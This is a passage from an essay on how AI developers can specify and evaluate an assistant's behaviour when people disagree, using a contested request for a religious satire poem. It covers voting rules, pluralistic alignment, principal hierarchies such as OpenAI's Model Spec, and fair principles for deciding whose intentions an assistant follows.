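But this reply works only for people who have accepted the rule. Paid annotators haven't agreed to a Borda count, and most presumably don't know that training approximates one. Gordon and colleagues cite evidence that juries of a platform's members can make its decisions seem more legitimate, but the people represented in a simulated jury never met, deliberated or agreed to serve.

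The team also has to adopt its rule in advance, as with any tie-breaker. If the nine vote on the rule while considering the poem, they will probably split 4–3–2 again, because plurality gives the four their favourite response, the runoff gives the three theirs, and pairwise majority gives the two theirs.

Even then, a procedure can have the authority to decide for a group without showing what the group wants. Suppose the team agrees to roll a die whenever it is divided, and the die selects D. The procedure is fair, everyone consented to it, and the assistant now has a definite instruction, but the roll doesn't show that the team wanted D all along. A runoff does use the members' rankings, but other fair rules would have selected W or M from the same rankings, so the runoff's authority comes from the team's agreement to use it.

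Someone could object that a group's intention is whatever its accepted procedure produces, so the procedure has no prior intention to reveal. Voting theory doesn't settle this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, "preference" is partly a term of art in that theory, and Arrow's talk of social preferences doesn't presuppose that groups have beliefs and desires. The economist James Buchanan criticised Arrow for expecting collective choices to have the properties of an individual's. If Buchanan was right, a cycle doesn't show that the group is irrational, because the group isn't a single chooser.

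A developer doesn't have to resolve that dispute, because on either view "what the policy team intends" has no definite meaning for the poem until the team has a rule for combining its members' answers. Which response the phrase then refers to depends on that rule. The index must therefore include the rule as well as the group. Sometimes it must also include the list of candidates, since under a Borda count, including a clumsy paraphrase among them was enough to change the winner from the milder version to the full poem.

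## What to specify for contested inputs under each view

Whichever view is right, somebody has to tell the assistant how to handle the poem request. The best instruction depends on why the annotators disagree, because a rule that works when people have different standards can work badly when some are mistaken or undecided.

### If there is no intended response

If no single response is the intended one, the developer can permit several responses, choose one, have the assistant present the options, or have it abstain.

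If the specification permits the poem, the milder version and a refusal, testers can't count any of them as an error. That is reasonable when annotators accept one another's answers, but Amira, Ben and Chloe each reject two of the three. The specification would also let the same user get a poem on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday, unless the developer also requires the assistant to treat similar requests alike.

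The developer could instead choose the milder version and say openly that this is a decision. The entry might state that careful annotators split 4–3–3, that the developer chose the milder version to limit offence, and that it will review the choice in six months. Without such a note, people who later train or test the assistant may take the rule as evidence of what users want. The review date is also useful because rules that never change can cause problems. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that a specification of values becomes a trap once it stops changing in response to the process it governs. Spizzirri is mainly worried about highly autonomous systems, and accepts that fixed rules are often adequate for narrow tools that people monitor.

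*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of pluralistic alignment, one of which is presenting the options. A model is **Overton-pluralistic** if it gives all the reasonable answers to a question instead of picking one. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Developers may add further limits, such as safety rules, and they have to decide how much support is enough. At a threshold of 25% of annotators, all three responses to the poem request are reasonable, but at 35%, only the poem is.

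Presenting both sides seems to work well for political questions. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on divisive issues such as abortion and gun control, and had them rate AI responses about those issues. One type of response gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. On average, the two sides' approval of these responses differed by less than 5%.

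Presenting both sides works less well for the poem, because the assistant has to write the poem to include it, and adding the case for refusing won't satisfy Ben, who wanted a refusal. An assistant can abstain from saying whether abortion should be legal without taking either side, but if it abstains from writing the poem, it does what Ben wanted. The assistant could describe the three options and let the user choose, but that makes the user the principal, as some versions of the relative view recommend.

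### If the intended response depends on the person

On the relative view, the specification needs a placeholder for the principal. "Follow the user's own standard for religious satire, within the company's limits" is a single rule, but under it the AI writes the poem for Amira and refuses to write it for Ben.

An assistant can follow such a rule only if it can adapt to different standards. Sorensen and colleagues call a model **steerably pluralistic** if its responses faithfully reflect whatever perspective it is given. They add that developers have to decide which perspectives to allow, and that broad categories can obscure the differences between the people in them.

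A change in the assistant's behaviour doesn't show that it has adapted correctly, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works. Suppose religious users want the assistant to write such poems 50% of the time. It writes them 60% of the time when it knows nothing about the user, but only 20% of the time when told that the user is religious. The information has changed its behaviour a lot, but has moved it from 10 to 30 percentage points away from what religious users want. To detect this, the developer needs evidence from religious users themselves.

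The specification also needs a rule for when the assistant doesn't know who the principal is or what that person wants. If the user is present and the answer would change the response, the assistant can ask. If it is processing requests overnight with no one to ask, it needs a default. The relative view doesn't determine that default, so the developer has to stipulate one here too. Where two known principals want different things, the specification has to say which principal takes priority.

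*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues for a standard that doesn't depend on any one person's preferences. An AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those norms. This could settle many cases that Amira and Ben would decide differently. But the people negotiating may disagree about how a good assistant handles religious satire, and then the role doesn't determine the response either.

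### If people are mistaken or undecided

If there is one right answer despite the disagreement, the specification should state what evidence would reveal it. If annotators disagree about a poem because some think it is illegal, a lawyer's opinion is more useful than another hundred labels. If they disagree because the guidelines don't define "satirical", the developer should rewrite the guidelines and have the annotators label the poem again. Until the answer is known, the assistant needs a rule, which the developer should mark as provisional.

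Presenting the full range of answers is risky in this case because it can make a wrong answer seem as credible as a correct one, which Sorensen and colleagues call false balance. They suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, though they noted in 2024 that language models struggled with this.

If people are undecided because they have never thought about religious satire, the developer can give them time to think. That won't help with Hana, who still finds neither response better after careful thought. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, lists three things an AI system could do when it identifies such a choice: defer to a human, pick arbitrarily, or resolve the choice by changing its own priorities. Wang thinks an arbitrary pick is fine when someone is choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but it seems wrong for the student in Jean-Paul Sartre's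 example, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother.

The poem is probably somewhere between these two cases. If Hana is the user, the assistant can leave the choice to her, or offer to write a draft that she is free to discard. That won't work if the assistant is supposed to follow the standards of many people, including Hana, and she isn't there to ask. Spizzirri points out that a system that has to act must then weight the values implicitly, break the tie arbitrarily or defer to a human, and that having humans review every decision doesn't scale.

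### Matching the population's answers

The remaining form of pluralism that Sorensen and colleagues describe is **distributional**, meaning that a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. Asked for the poem, the assistant would write it 40% of the time, write the milder version 30% and decline 30%.

If each person accepts only one response, this does worse than simply following the largest group. Someone in Amira's camp has a 40% chance of getting the response she wants, and someone in either of the other camps has a 30% chance. On average, the assistant satisfies

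0.4 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 34%

of people, whereas always writing the poem satisfies 40%. With a 60–40 split between two responses, matching satisfies 52% and always following the majority satisfies 60%.

The other views don't recommend matching the distribution of answers either. If all three responses are acceptable, the assistant may give them in any proportion, and there is no reason to prefer 4:3:3. If there is one right answer, matching reproduces people's mistakes as often as people make them. And how often other people gave each answer is no reason for Hana to choose one response over another.

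The best case for matching is that it works like a fair lottery, in which each camp's chance of getting its way is proportional to its size. But like the policy team's die roll, a lottery binds only people who have agreed to it, and few people who ask an assistant for a poem have agreed to one.

Matching is more useful when a model is meant to describe people. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it for simulating populations and piloting surveys, but say it may be undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control, as in customer support. They also found that training on human feedback or example answers usually moved language models further from the public's answers to opinion surveys. For one version of Llama 2, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53, where 0 means an exact match. This change makes a model worse at predicting survey answers, but it doesn't show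 that an assistant's responses are wrong.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Suppose 100 people use a form that offers only "write it" and "decline", and 60 tick "write it". The developer can either adopt one rule, to write the poem for everyone, or personalise the response. The personalised assistant is meant to give each person the response they ticked, but it misidentifies 10% of the people on each side. The table shows how many people get a response they would accept if they had the facts right.

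| Why the 100 people split 60–40 | One rule: write it | Personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Each accepts only the response they ticked | 60 | 90 |
| Everyone accepts both responses | 100 | 100 |
| 30 accept only the poem, 10 accept only a refusal, and 60 accept both | 90 | 96 |
| The 40 wrongly think the poem is illegal, and would otherwise want it written | 100 | 58 |
| The 40 object to the assistant writing the poem for anybody | 60 | 54 |

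If people really have different standards, personalising raises the number satisfied from 60 to 90. If everyone accepts both responses, it satisfies no one extra, and the developer has paid to collect information about users that the assistant didn't need.

Personalising does harm when 40 of the 100 people are mistaken about the law. The assistant writes the poem for 54 of the 60 who asked for it and, by accident, for 4 of the others. It refuses the remaining 42, although all of them would want the poem if they knew the law. A developer who corrected the mistake and used one rule would satisfy everyone.

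The last row concerns people like the believer who comes across Amira's poem online. They aren't satisfied when the assistant refuses them personally, because it still writes the poem for others. Personalising therefore satisfies only the 54 supporters whom the assistant identifies correctly.

Even when each person accepts only one response and cares only about their own assistant, personalising satisfies more people than the majority's rule only if the rate of misidentification is lower than the minority's share. With a 95–5 split, a personalised assistant that misidentifies 10% of people satisfies 90%, while the single rule satisfies 95%. This calculation counts every unsatisfied person equally, but the developer should weight the two errors differently if sending a mocking poem to someone who finds it deeply offensive is much worse than refusing someone who wanted it.

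All five rows could produce the same 60–40 vote, so the developer needs response sets and people's reasons to tell them apart. Results from Stray and colleagues suggest that some political splits are closer to the second row than they look. On average, approval was less than 10% lower for balanced responses than for responses written from the participant's own side. People who disagree about gun control may therefore be happy with the same answer about it. But participants rated single responses to political questions, so the study doesn't show how many people would accept both a poem and a refusal.

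### Can current systems express indecision?

Asking the user or leaving a choice open helps only if the assistant does so on the right requests. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with choices about which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents.

In one experiment, people and models had to choose a patient in each of 14 such cases, and each model went through the series 60 times. About 17% of people's choices differed from the majority choice for the case, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the models' choices. This comparison is hard to interpret because the human figure comes from many people, while each model's figure comes from one system answering repeatedly. A single person who answered 60 times might be just as consistent.

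A second experiment gives better evidence because it let people and models choose to flip a coin. People chose the coin flip much more often than the models did. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made some difference for a few models, but they still seldom chose it.

Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, including decisions to flip a coin. The models began to express indecision, but more than 60% of their indecisive answers came in cases where the person had made a choice. They also missed more than 75% of the cases where the person was undecided. Some of these errors were probably unavoidable, because the models' input described the patients but not the person deciding. If one person flipped a coin and another chose the younger patient in the same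 case, no model could have predicted both.

These results may not apply to current assistants, because the study tested models that developers have since replaced, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. But *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a larger test, also found problems when it gave 20 language models questions that they shouldn't have answered definitively, including underspecified and subjective ones. Training models to reason at length before answering made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average.

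Some evidence suggests that part of the difficulty is expressing doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable, but their answers often don't indicate when it isn't. Training may help, since *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports better abstention when developers reward efficient reasoning. But many of the questions in such tests are maths problems with a missing number. A model could learn to detect the missing number and still not detect that Hana finds two responses on a par.

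### Why an optimiser can miss a hard choice

Wang thinks the way some AI systems work prevents them from identifying hard choices. His argument concerns agents that pursue several objectives at once, such as a self-driving car that balances safety, comfort and progress. Engineers commonly give each objective a weight and have the agent choose the option with the highest total.

Suppose an agent scores the poem 8 for free expression and 2 for respect, and scores a refusal 2 and 8. With equal weights, both responses average 5, so the agent treats them as equal. If a wittier last line raises the poem's expression score to 8.2, its average becomes 5.1 and the agent chooses the poem. Even with the new line, Hana thinks neither response is better, but she doesn't think they are equal. The agent can't represent her view, because two averages are either equal or one is higher.

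Another common method, listing every option that no other option beats on all objectives, doesn't distinguish hard choices from easy ones. It would list both the poem and the refusal. But as Wang points out, it would also list both options in a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, because the cake does better on one objective, and nobody finds that choice hard. Measuring how evenly a system spreads its probability over the options doesn't identify hard choices either, because an even spread could also mean that the system lacks information or that the options are equally good.

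Wang suggests giving the agent several sets of weights and treating the choice as hard when they rank the options differently. Suppose one set gives expression a weight of 0.4 and another gives it 0.6. The refusal leads by 5.6 to 4.4 under the first set, and the poem leads by the same margin under the second. The wittier line raises the poem's total under the first set only to 4.48, so the two rankings still differ, just as Hana remains undecided.

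The developer still has to choose which sets of weights to include. If they ranged only from 0.4 to 0.45, declining would score higher under every set and the agent wouldn't treat the choice as hard. Supervaluationists have the same difficulty saying which sharpenings are admissible.

Wang acknowledges that the argument also doesn't apply directly to language models, because they predict text and don't add up scores for real options. A language model can write that a choice is hard, but Wang doubts that this counts as identifying a hard choice, since the model may only be predicting what people would say. An accurate prediction would still be enough for a developer who wants the assistant to stop and ask Hana. In practice, accurate predictions are hard to achieve because training data rarely record whether someone preferred an option or just picked it.

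### Judging behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Developers often want to know whether a system behaves as intended on requests unlike those in its training. If it keeps its skills on such requests but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend, this is called **goal misgeneralisation**. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, researchers usually describe it as a mismatch between the goal the system learned and the one people intended. Developers can show such a mismatch on a new input only if people intended a goal for that input.

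Suppose an assistant was trained on many requests for satire about politicians, and every annotator wanted it to comply. A tester then asks for the poem about the founder of a religion, and the assistant writes it. The training examples fit both the rule "write satire about public figures" and the rule "write satire unless it mocks something sacred". Amira would say the assistant generalised correctly, and Ben would say it failed. Unless the tester has said whose intention counts, or something else fixes the intended response, the test shows how the assistant behaved but not whether it failed.

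The tester can still learn a lot without naming a principal. If the assistant mocks the founder of one religion but refuses to mock the founder of another in an otherwise identical request, the tester can report the inconsistency. The tester can also report a poem that makes no sense, since neither Amira nor Ben wants one.

An evaluation report should name the principal for each contested item before calling the assistant's behaviour a failure, or exclude the item from the score. For example, others can check the claim that "the assistant followed the company's March policy on 80 of 100 contested requests". If the principal is a group, the report should state how the members' answers were combined. If items are excluded, it should state how many and why, because dropping every difficult request would make almost any system look good.

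If the principal is specified only vaguely, as "our users" for example, large errors can go unnoticed. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80% of people prefer option A and another in which 20% do. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second is wrong by 60 percentage points about each, but its prediction of 50% for the whole population is exactly right. Accuracy scores can mislead in a similar way. In one domain studied in *Whose Alignment?* (2026), models had similar accuracy but differed greatly in how well their decision processes matched the organisation's.

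### Can "undefined" become an excuse?

A developer whose assistant behaves badly could say that people disagree about such requests, so there was no particular thing the assistant should have done. Finding more disagreement would then let the developer avoid blame for more of the assistant's behaviour.

This excuse often fails because people who disagree about the best response may still agree about which responses are bad. If the assistant writes a poem that accuses the founder of invented crimes, it has acted wrongly by all ten annotators' standards, even if the right response to the request is undefined. Similarly, in the larger kidney study, people were divided over some pairs of patients, but typically more than 90% agreed when one patient was better placed in every respect.

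But 90% isn't everyone, and if one annotator in a thousand would accept the invented crimes, a developer who requires unanimity could claim that this response is contested too. The developer therefore has to say in advance whose acceptance counts and how much is enough, and defend that choice. With a low threshold, the developer could excuse nearly anything, while with a high one they would treat many minority standards as mistakes.

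Failing only the responses that every annotator rejects is also a weak test of whether a response is good. Six of ten annotators might accept a poem that the other four consider a serious attack on their community. The poem passes because somebody accepts it, but the four still have a complaint. If the developer chose to permit such poems, the complaint is about that choice, and the developer can't answer it by pointing out that the annotators disagreed.

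Before a test begins, developers should fix the list of requests to be excluded as contested. A tester who marks a request as contested only after the assistant has given an embarrassing answer may be hiding a failure rather than describing the request.

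## Choosing whose answer the system should follow

A tester can check whether an assistant followed the company's March policy, but somebody first has to decide that the company's policy is the one that counts. When a request is contested, that decision often determines the response, because the people who could be the principal want different things.

### Five candidates for one poem

Suppose Amira asks for the satirical poem through a writing app and plans to post it online. The app belongs to a business that sells mainly to schools and has told the assistant to keep all humour gentle. The business rents the model from an AI company, whose rules allow satire of religious figures but not abuse of believers. Ben's congregation reveres the founder. In a survey of adults in Amira's country, 55% think an assistant should write such poems and 45% think it should refuse.

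| Principal | Intended response | Case for this principal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | The poem | Amira made the request and will use the result | The poem affects other people too |
| The deploying business | The milder version | It runs the app and answers to the schools | Amira may not know about its instruction |
| The AI company | The poem, without abuse of believers | It built the model and controls its training | Hardly anyone who lives with its rules chose it |
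| The people affected | A refusal | Ben's congregation is the target of the mockery | Any offended group could block what others want |
| The public | The poem | It includes both Amira and Ben | A different public could want something else |

The last difficulty can reverse the public's answer. Suppose Amira's country has 10 million adults, and a neighbouring country with 30 million adults uses the same assistant. If only 30% of the neighbours want it to write the poem, support across the two countries is about 36% (14.5 million of 40 million). The majority answer is then a refusal, although nobody has changed their mind.

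It can also be unclear who holds a role. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an assistant running inside another company's application cannot tell whether there is an end user separate from that company. The person typing might be Amira or an employee of the company who is testing the app.

### What an index has to contain

"Follow the user" becomes ambiguous when Amira hands her laptop to Ben. If the index refers to the role of user, Ben is now the principal and the assistant should decline to write the poem. If it refers to Amira, she is still the principal and the assistant should write it.

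The index also needs a date, because people change their minds and companies rewrite their rules. Until September 2025, the top two levels of authority in OpenAI's Spec had equal standing. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI then put one above the other, so "the response OpenAI intends" could have changed that month wherever the two levels conflicted. OpenAI tells each model to follow the edition of the Spec it learned in training and to ignore earlier and later ones. A tester who grades an old model against the newest edition is therefore using a standard that OpenAI told the model to ignore.

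The answer may also depend on what the principal knows and which of her attitudes count. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things about a person that an AI system could follow. Amira might type "Write a savage poem about the founder for Leo's leaving party" without knowing that Leo has just joined the religion.

| What the assistant follows | What it means for Amira | Likely response |
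|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she typed | A savage poem |
| Expressed intentions | What she meant, which was to make the party laugh | A funny poem, perhaps less savage |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests, since she usually deletes the harshest lines | The milder version |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and knew about Leo | A poem about something else |
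| Interests | What is objectively best for her, such as keeping her friend | A poem about something else |
| Values | What the assistant morally ought to do, as she or her society sees it | Depends on whose moral beliefs count |

So the response can change even after the developer has chosen Amira as the principal. Gabriel finds problems with each of the first five. Revealed preferences, for example, are hard to infer because many goals fit the same behaviour. Amira may have deleted those lines because they were harsh, or because they didn't scan. Following informed preferences avoids mistakes about Leo, but a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone.

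Finally, the index must specify which matters the principal may decide. Amira might be entitled to choose the poem's subject and tone but not to have the assistant email it to Ben's congregation. OpenAI requires such limits when an assistant acts for someone over many steps. The assistant and that person must agree which goals it may pursue, what it may spend, when it must stop to ask and when the agreement expires. In OpenAI's example, an assistant booking a business trip to London proposes a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours.

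A usable index for the poem might therefore be "the subject and tone that the person making this request wants when she makes it, given what she knows and any facts the assistant can tell her". It still needs a rule for Amira's unsettled days, but two testers could apply it and expect to agree on most requests.

Researchers often publish without specifying the behaviour they want from a system. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) started with 37,260 abstracts of papers on language technology from 2022 to 2025 and narrowed them to 281 about making AI behave in socially desirable ways. Annotators used each paper's title and abstract to label the behaviour it aimed for, such as safety or low toxicity, and the most frequent label was "underspecified".

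Labelling abstracts probably exaggerates the problem, since a paper may define its target later on. But the labels also understate it in one respect, because a paper about reducing toxicity counts as having a stated target even if it never explains whose standard of toxicity it uses. Dönmez and Falenska read some of the papers more closely and found that researchers often left the relevant population underdefined too. They also describe a group of 75 papers that treat alignment as optimising for preferences, and think the available preference data shape this work. If so, the principal is in effect whoever happened to label the dataset.

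### How OpenAI ranks the candidates

OpenAI assigns every instruction one of five levels of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. It calls a business that builds on its models a "developer", so the deploying business in the example above is a developer.

1. **Root:** rules in the Spec that nobody can override in a conversation.
2. **System:** rules that OpenAI can vary, for example by product or by the user's age.
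3. **Developer:** instructions from the deploying business.
4. **User:** instructions from the person using the assistant.
5. **Guideline:** defaults that give way to mere hints in the context, as when a request for a realistic pirate voice permits swearing.

This is the ranking in the October 2025 edition. OpenAI mentions no change to the order in its notes on the new editions of December 2025 and August 2026.

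Under this ranking, the assistant should write the milder version for Amira, because the business has asked for gentle humour and outranks her. It shouldn't let her think that this is the sharpest satire it can write. When a higher instruction materially changes a reply, OpenAI wants the assistant to avoid misleading the user about it, unless the instruction is explicitly confidential. For example, if a business has restricted the assistant to metric units and a user asks for a distance in miles, the assistant should say that it can't use miles.

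If Amira asks in ChatGPT, OpenAI is the only company involved, and the answer changes. OpenAI wants its models to comply with creative requests unless a rule requires them to refuse. A root rule forbids insults and demeaning language aimed at a religious group. Together these rules seem to favour writing the full poem, as long as it mocks the founder and not his followers. But many followers would regard an insult to the founder as an insult to them, and the word "demeaning" is too vague to settle whether they are right.

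For contested questions, some of OpenAI's rules make the answer depend on a principal, some allow several answers, and others specify a single answer.

| Situation | What OpenAI wants the assistant to do | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| The business and the user give conflicting instructions | Follow the business | Indexes the answer |
| A user asks whether euthanasia should be legal | Give relevant laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance, unless instructed otherwise | Stipulates a default that a principal can replace |
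| A user asks whether it believes in affirmative action | Either disclaim any opinion and offer perspectives, or call the topic complex and summarise both sides | Permits several answers |
| A user asks whether genocide is justified | State clearly that it is wrong | Stipulates the answer |
| The user's goals are unclear | Assume goals like those of an average, reasonable person | Indexes the answer to an imagined person |
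| Two root rules conflict | Default to inaction | Stipulates the answer |

The ranking can change which answer is acceptable. If a business tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action would, the acceptable reply to the same question becomes "No", followed by an argument. OpenAI notes that the user may not know that the business changed the default.

When somebody wants a pancake recipe, it is sensible for the system to follow what an average, reasonable person would want. Amira and Ben are both reasonable but disagree about the poem, and averaging their answers doesn't produce a response.

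OpenAI gives businesses so much control mainly because it trusts that businesses imposing overly restrictive rules on users will be less competitive in an open market. That may be true of writing apps, because Amira can easily switch to another. Competition protects her less when a school or employer has chosen the app for her, and it doesn't protect Ben at all, because he isn't a customer.

### Consulting the public

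The public has no level of its own in this ranking. OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit all of humanity, but it describes this as a goal for the company and not one that its models should pursue autonomously. The public can influence the assistant only by influencing the people who write the rules.

OpenAI has tried to let it do so. The edition it published the month after its 2025 consultation contained several improvements based on public input, but OpenAI decided which suggestions to adopt. In Coyne's terms, the participants provided evidence about what people want but had no authority to decide.

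Giving them that authority would require a much larger sample. The roughly 1,000 participants came from 19 countries, or about 53 per country on average. Even if those 53 were chosen at random, a sample from a country split evenly over the poem could easily show anything from 37% to 63% in favour. The full sample can reveal broad patterns across the whole group, but it can't reliably show what the majority in Amira's country wants. The participants' 80% agreement with the Spec also doesn't show how closely they agreed with one another.

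### Fair principles for people who disagree

Choosing one of the five candidates favours some people's values over others'. Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, thinks there may be a fairer way to proceed. He argues that designers shouldn't try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines, for three reasons:

1. No existing theory is likely to contain the whole truth. Each of the main Western ones has implausible implications in some cases or leaves too much open.
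2. Even somebody who had found the true theory couldn't expect to convince everyone by evidence and reason alone. Gabriel takes this from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that reasonable people will always hold different views about how to live.
3. Building the theory into a powerful technology anyway would impose it on people who reject it, which could become a form of domination.

He concludes that the task is to find principles that people with different values could accept as fair, even if for different reasons. One person may support a rule against torture because life is sacred, and another because the rule reduces suffering.

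A realist, who thinks the poem request has one right answer, can accept all three reasons and still think that Ben is wrong. The argument is only that being right doesn't by itself give anyone the authority to decide for everybody else.

Gabriel explores three ways to find fair principles. One is to look for an overlap in what people already believe, and he thinks human rights are the most promising candidate. Rights not to suffer violence have wide support, but they rule out only some actions and leave open what a system should do otherwise. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance but have less support. Published codes of AI ethics have the same problem. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents that found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what they meant. For the poem, human rights would rule out incitement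 to violence against believers. They wouldn't decide between the full poem and the milder version, and one assistant's refusal hardly violates Amira's freedom of expression.

Another way is Rawls's "veil of ignorance". People choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society, so they can't favour themselves. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests they would favour human control and might insist that AI helps the worst off. Someone who didn't know whether she was Amira or Ben might allow the assistant to write satire on request but not to send it to believers. However, the veil doesn't determine how to weigh offence against a lost joke, so if she thought offence mattered more, she might choose the milder version for everyone.

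The third method is to combine individual views by a fair procedure, which is subject to the voting paradoxes. All three methods are more useful for excluding bad responses than for choosing among responses that reasonable people defend.

The methods also rest on the premise that people are free and equal, which is a moral commitment too, though a widely shared one. Someone who believes that God has forbidden mocking the founder may see no reason why a hypothetical agreement among people should permit it.

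### Personalising within limits

Gabriel's argument allows a compromise in which everyone follows some shared rules and each person decides the rest. He mentions John Stuart Mill's Harm Principle, which has this structure because it leaves people free to act as they wish unless they would harm somebody else. Similarly, an assistant could write sharp satire for Amira and gentle satire for Chloe, but refuse to write either of them a poem that calls for attacks on believers.

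OpenAI sets such limits for its own consumer products, including ChatGPT. Personalisation there should never override anything above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. Amira's history can therefore affect style, but it can't quietly turn off the default of neutrality on moral questions, because that default has user-level authority and gives way only to an explicit instruction. OpenAI also says users can customise this default to match their preferred viewpoints. This is consistent with the limit only if explicit instructions don't count as personalisation. That reading makes sense, because Amira knows what she has asked for but may not know what the assistant has inferred about her.

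Most of the dispute is then about where to set the limits. If they allow all lawful satire, Amira gets her poem. If they require respect for religious figures, she gets the milder version at best, and personalisation affects only its length and rhyme scheme. "Personalise within limits" therefore makes some of the answers depend on the user, but somebody else has to decide how many.

### People affected by the answer

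Suppose the specification names the user as principal, Amira wants the poem, and the assistant writes it. By that standard, the response is the intended one. If she then sends the poem to Ben every morning for a week, he has a serious complaint, and telling him that he wasn't the principal doesn't answer it.

The intended response isn't automatically the right one, because a response can be exactly what the principal intended and still do wrong to someone else. The specification therefore needs constraints that protect people who have no authority over the assistant. OpenAI's constraints include a root rule on hateful content. In one of its examples, the assistant follows this rule by declining to help a user taunt a schoolmate for being gay, even though the schoolmate isn't part of the conversation. More generally, the assistant should consider the likely preferences of third parties when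 it interprets an instruction, although they can't give it instructions.

How well this works depends on whom its authors thought to protect. OpenAI's assistant won't write a flatmate ad that excludes white people, but it will write one that excludes parents. A single mother looking for a room may not see why excluding parents matters less.

Developers could avoid such gaps by making everyone affected a principal, but that would give Ben a say over poems he never reads. Gabriel warns against automatically counting preferences about other people's conduct, because doing so can restrict those people's freedom. It seems fair to protect Ben from receiving the poem every morning without letting him veto what Amira reads in private. Ben could reply that mocking the founder is wrong wherever it happens, and that the distinction between harm and mere disapproval already assumes he is mistaken. Mill's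 harm principle supports the distinction, but Amira and Ben might disagree about that principle too.

### Who decides who decides

People also disagree about whose intention counts, the question that the relative view uses to explain away disagreement about the poem. Of the ten annotators, five might say the user should decide, three the AI company and two the religious community. If the developer then asks which of these is the intended principal, the annotators can give the same three answers. Naming someone to choose the principal still leaves open who should choose that person.

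The best reply is that people can settle who has authority without agreeing about values. Two members of a town library may disagree about every book and still accept that the librarian decides which ones to buy. Law, contract or an agreed procedure can likewise settle who has authority over an AI system, even if Amira and Ben disagree about religion. A statute might make the deploying business responsible for what its app produces. The AI company's contract might require the business to enforce certain rules, and Amira accepts the app's terms when she signs up.

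This is enough to stop the regress in practice. A tester who wants to know whether the assistant behaved as intended can look up who had authority over the request and what they had decided. On this view, the intended response can be definite even when annotators disagree, because the annotators may have no authority over the request.

But the law leaves most requests open. Where satire of religion is legal, a company may usually either write the poem or decline. Where blasphemy is a crime, the law may require a refusal, so the intended response can differ between countries. A contract binds only the people who made it, and Ben hasn't signed one. A procedure can also give authority to a body that has no settled answer, like the policy team that split 4–3–3.

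Controlling a system is also different from having the right to control it. Root rules come only from the Spec, which OpenAI writes, so OpenAI has put itself at the top of its own ranking. The ranking establishes whose rules OpenAI's models should follow, but it doesn't justify OpenAI's position. Gabriel denies that someone gains the right to decide how people in a territory use AI just by governing it, and owning the model doesn't seem to give someone that right either.

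People who reject an authority can sometimes challenge it through another, such as a court or a legislature. They may lose, or find that no body has the power to hear them, which could easily happen to a believer in one country who objects to a company in another. Ben might also accept that the company was entitled to make its rule about satire but think the rule is wrong. His label would then still be "decline", even though he knows that the intended response under the company's authority is to write the poem.
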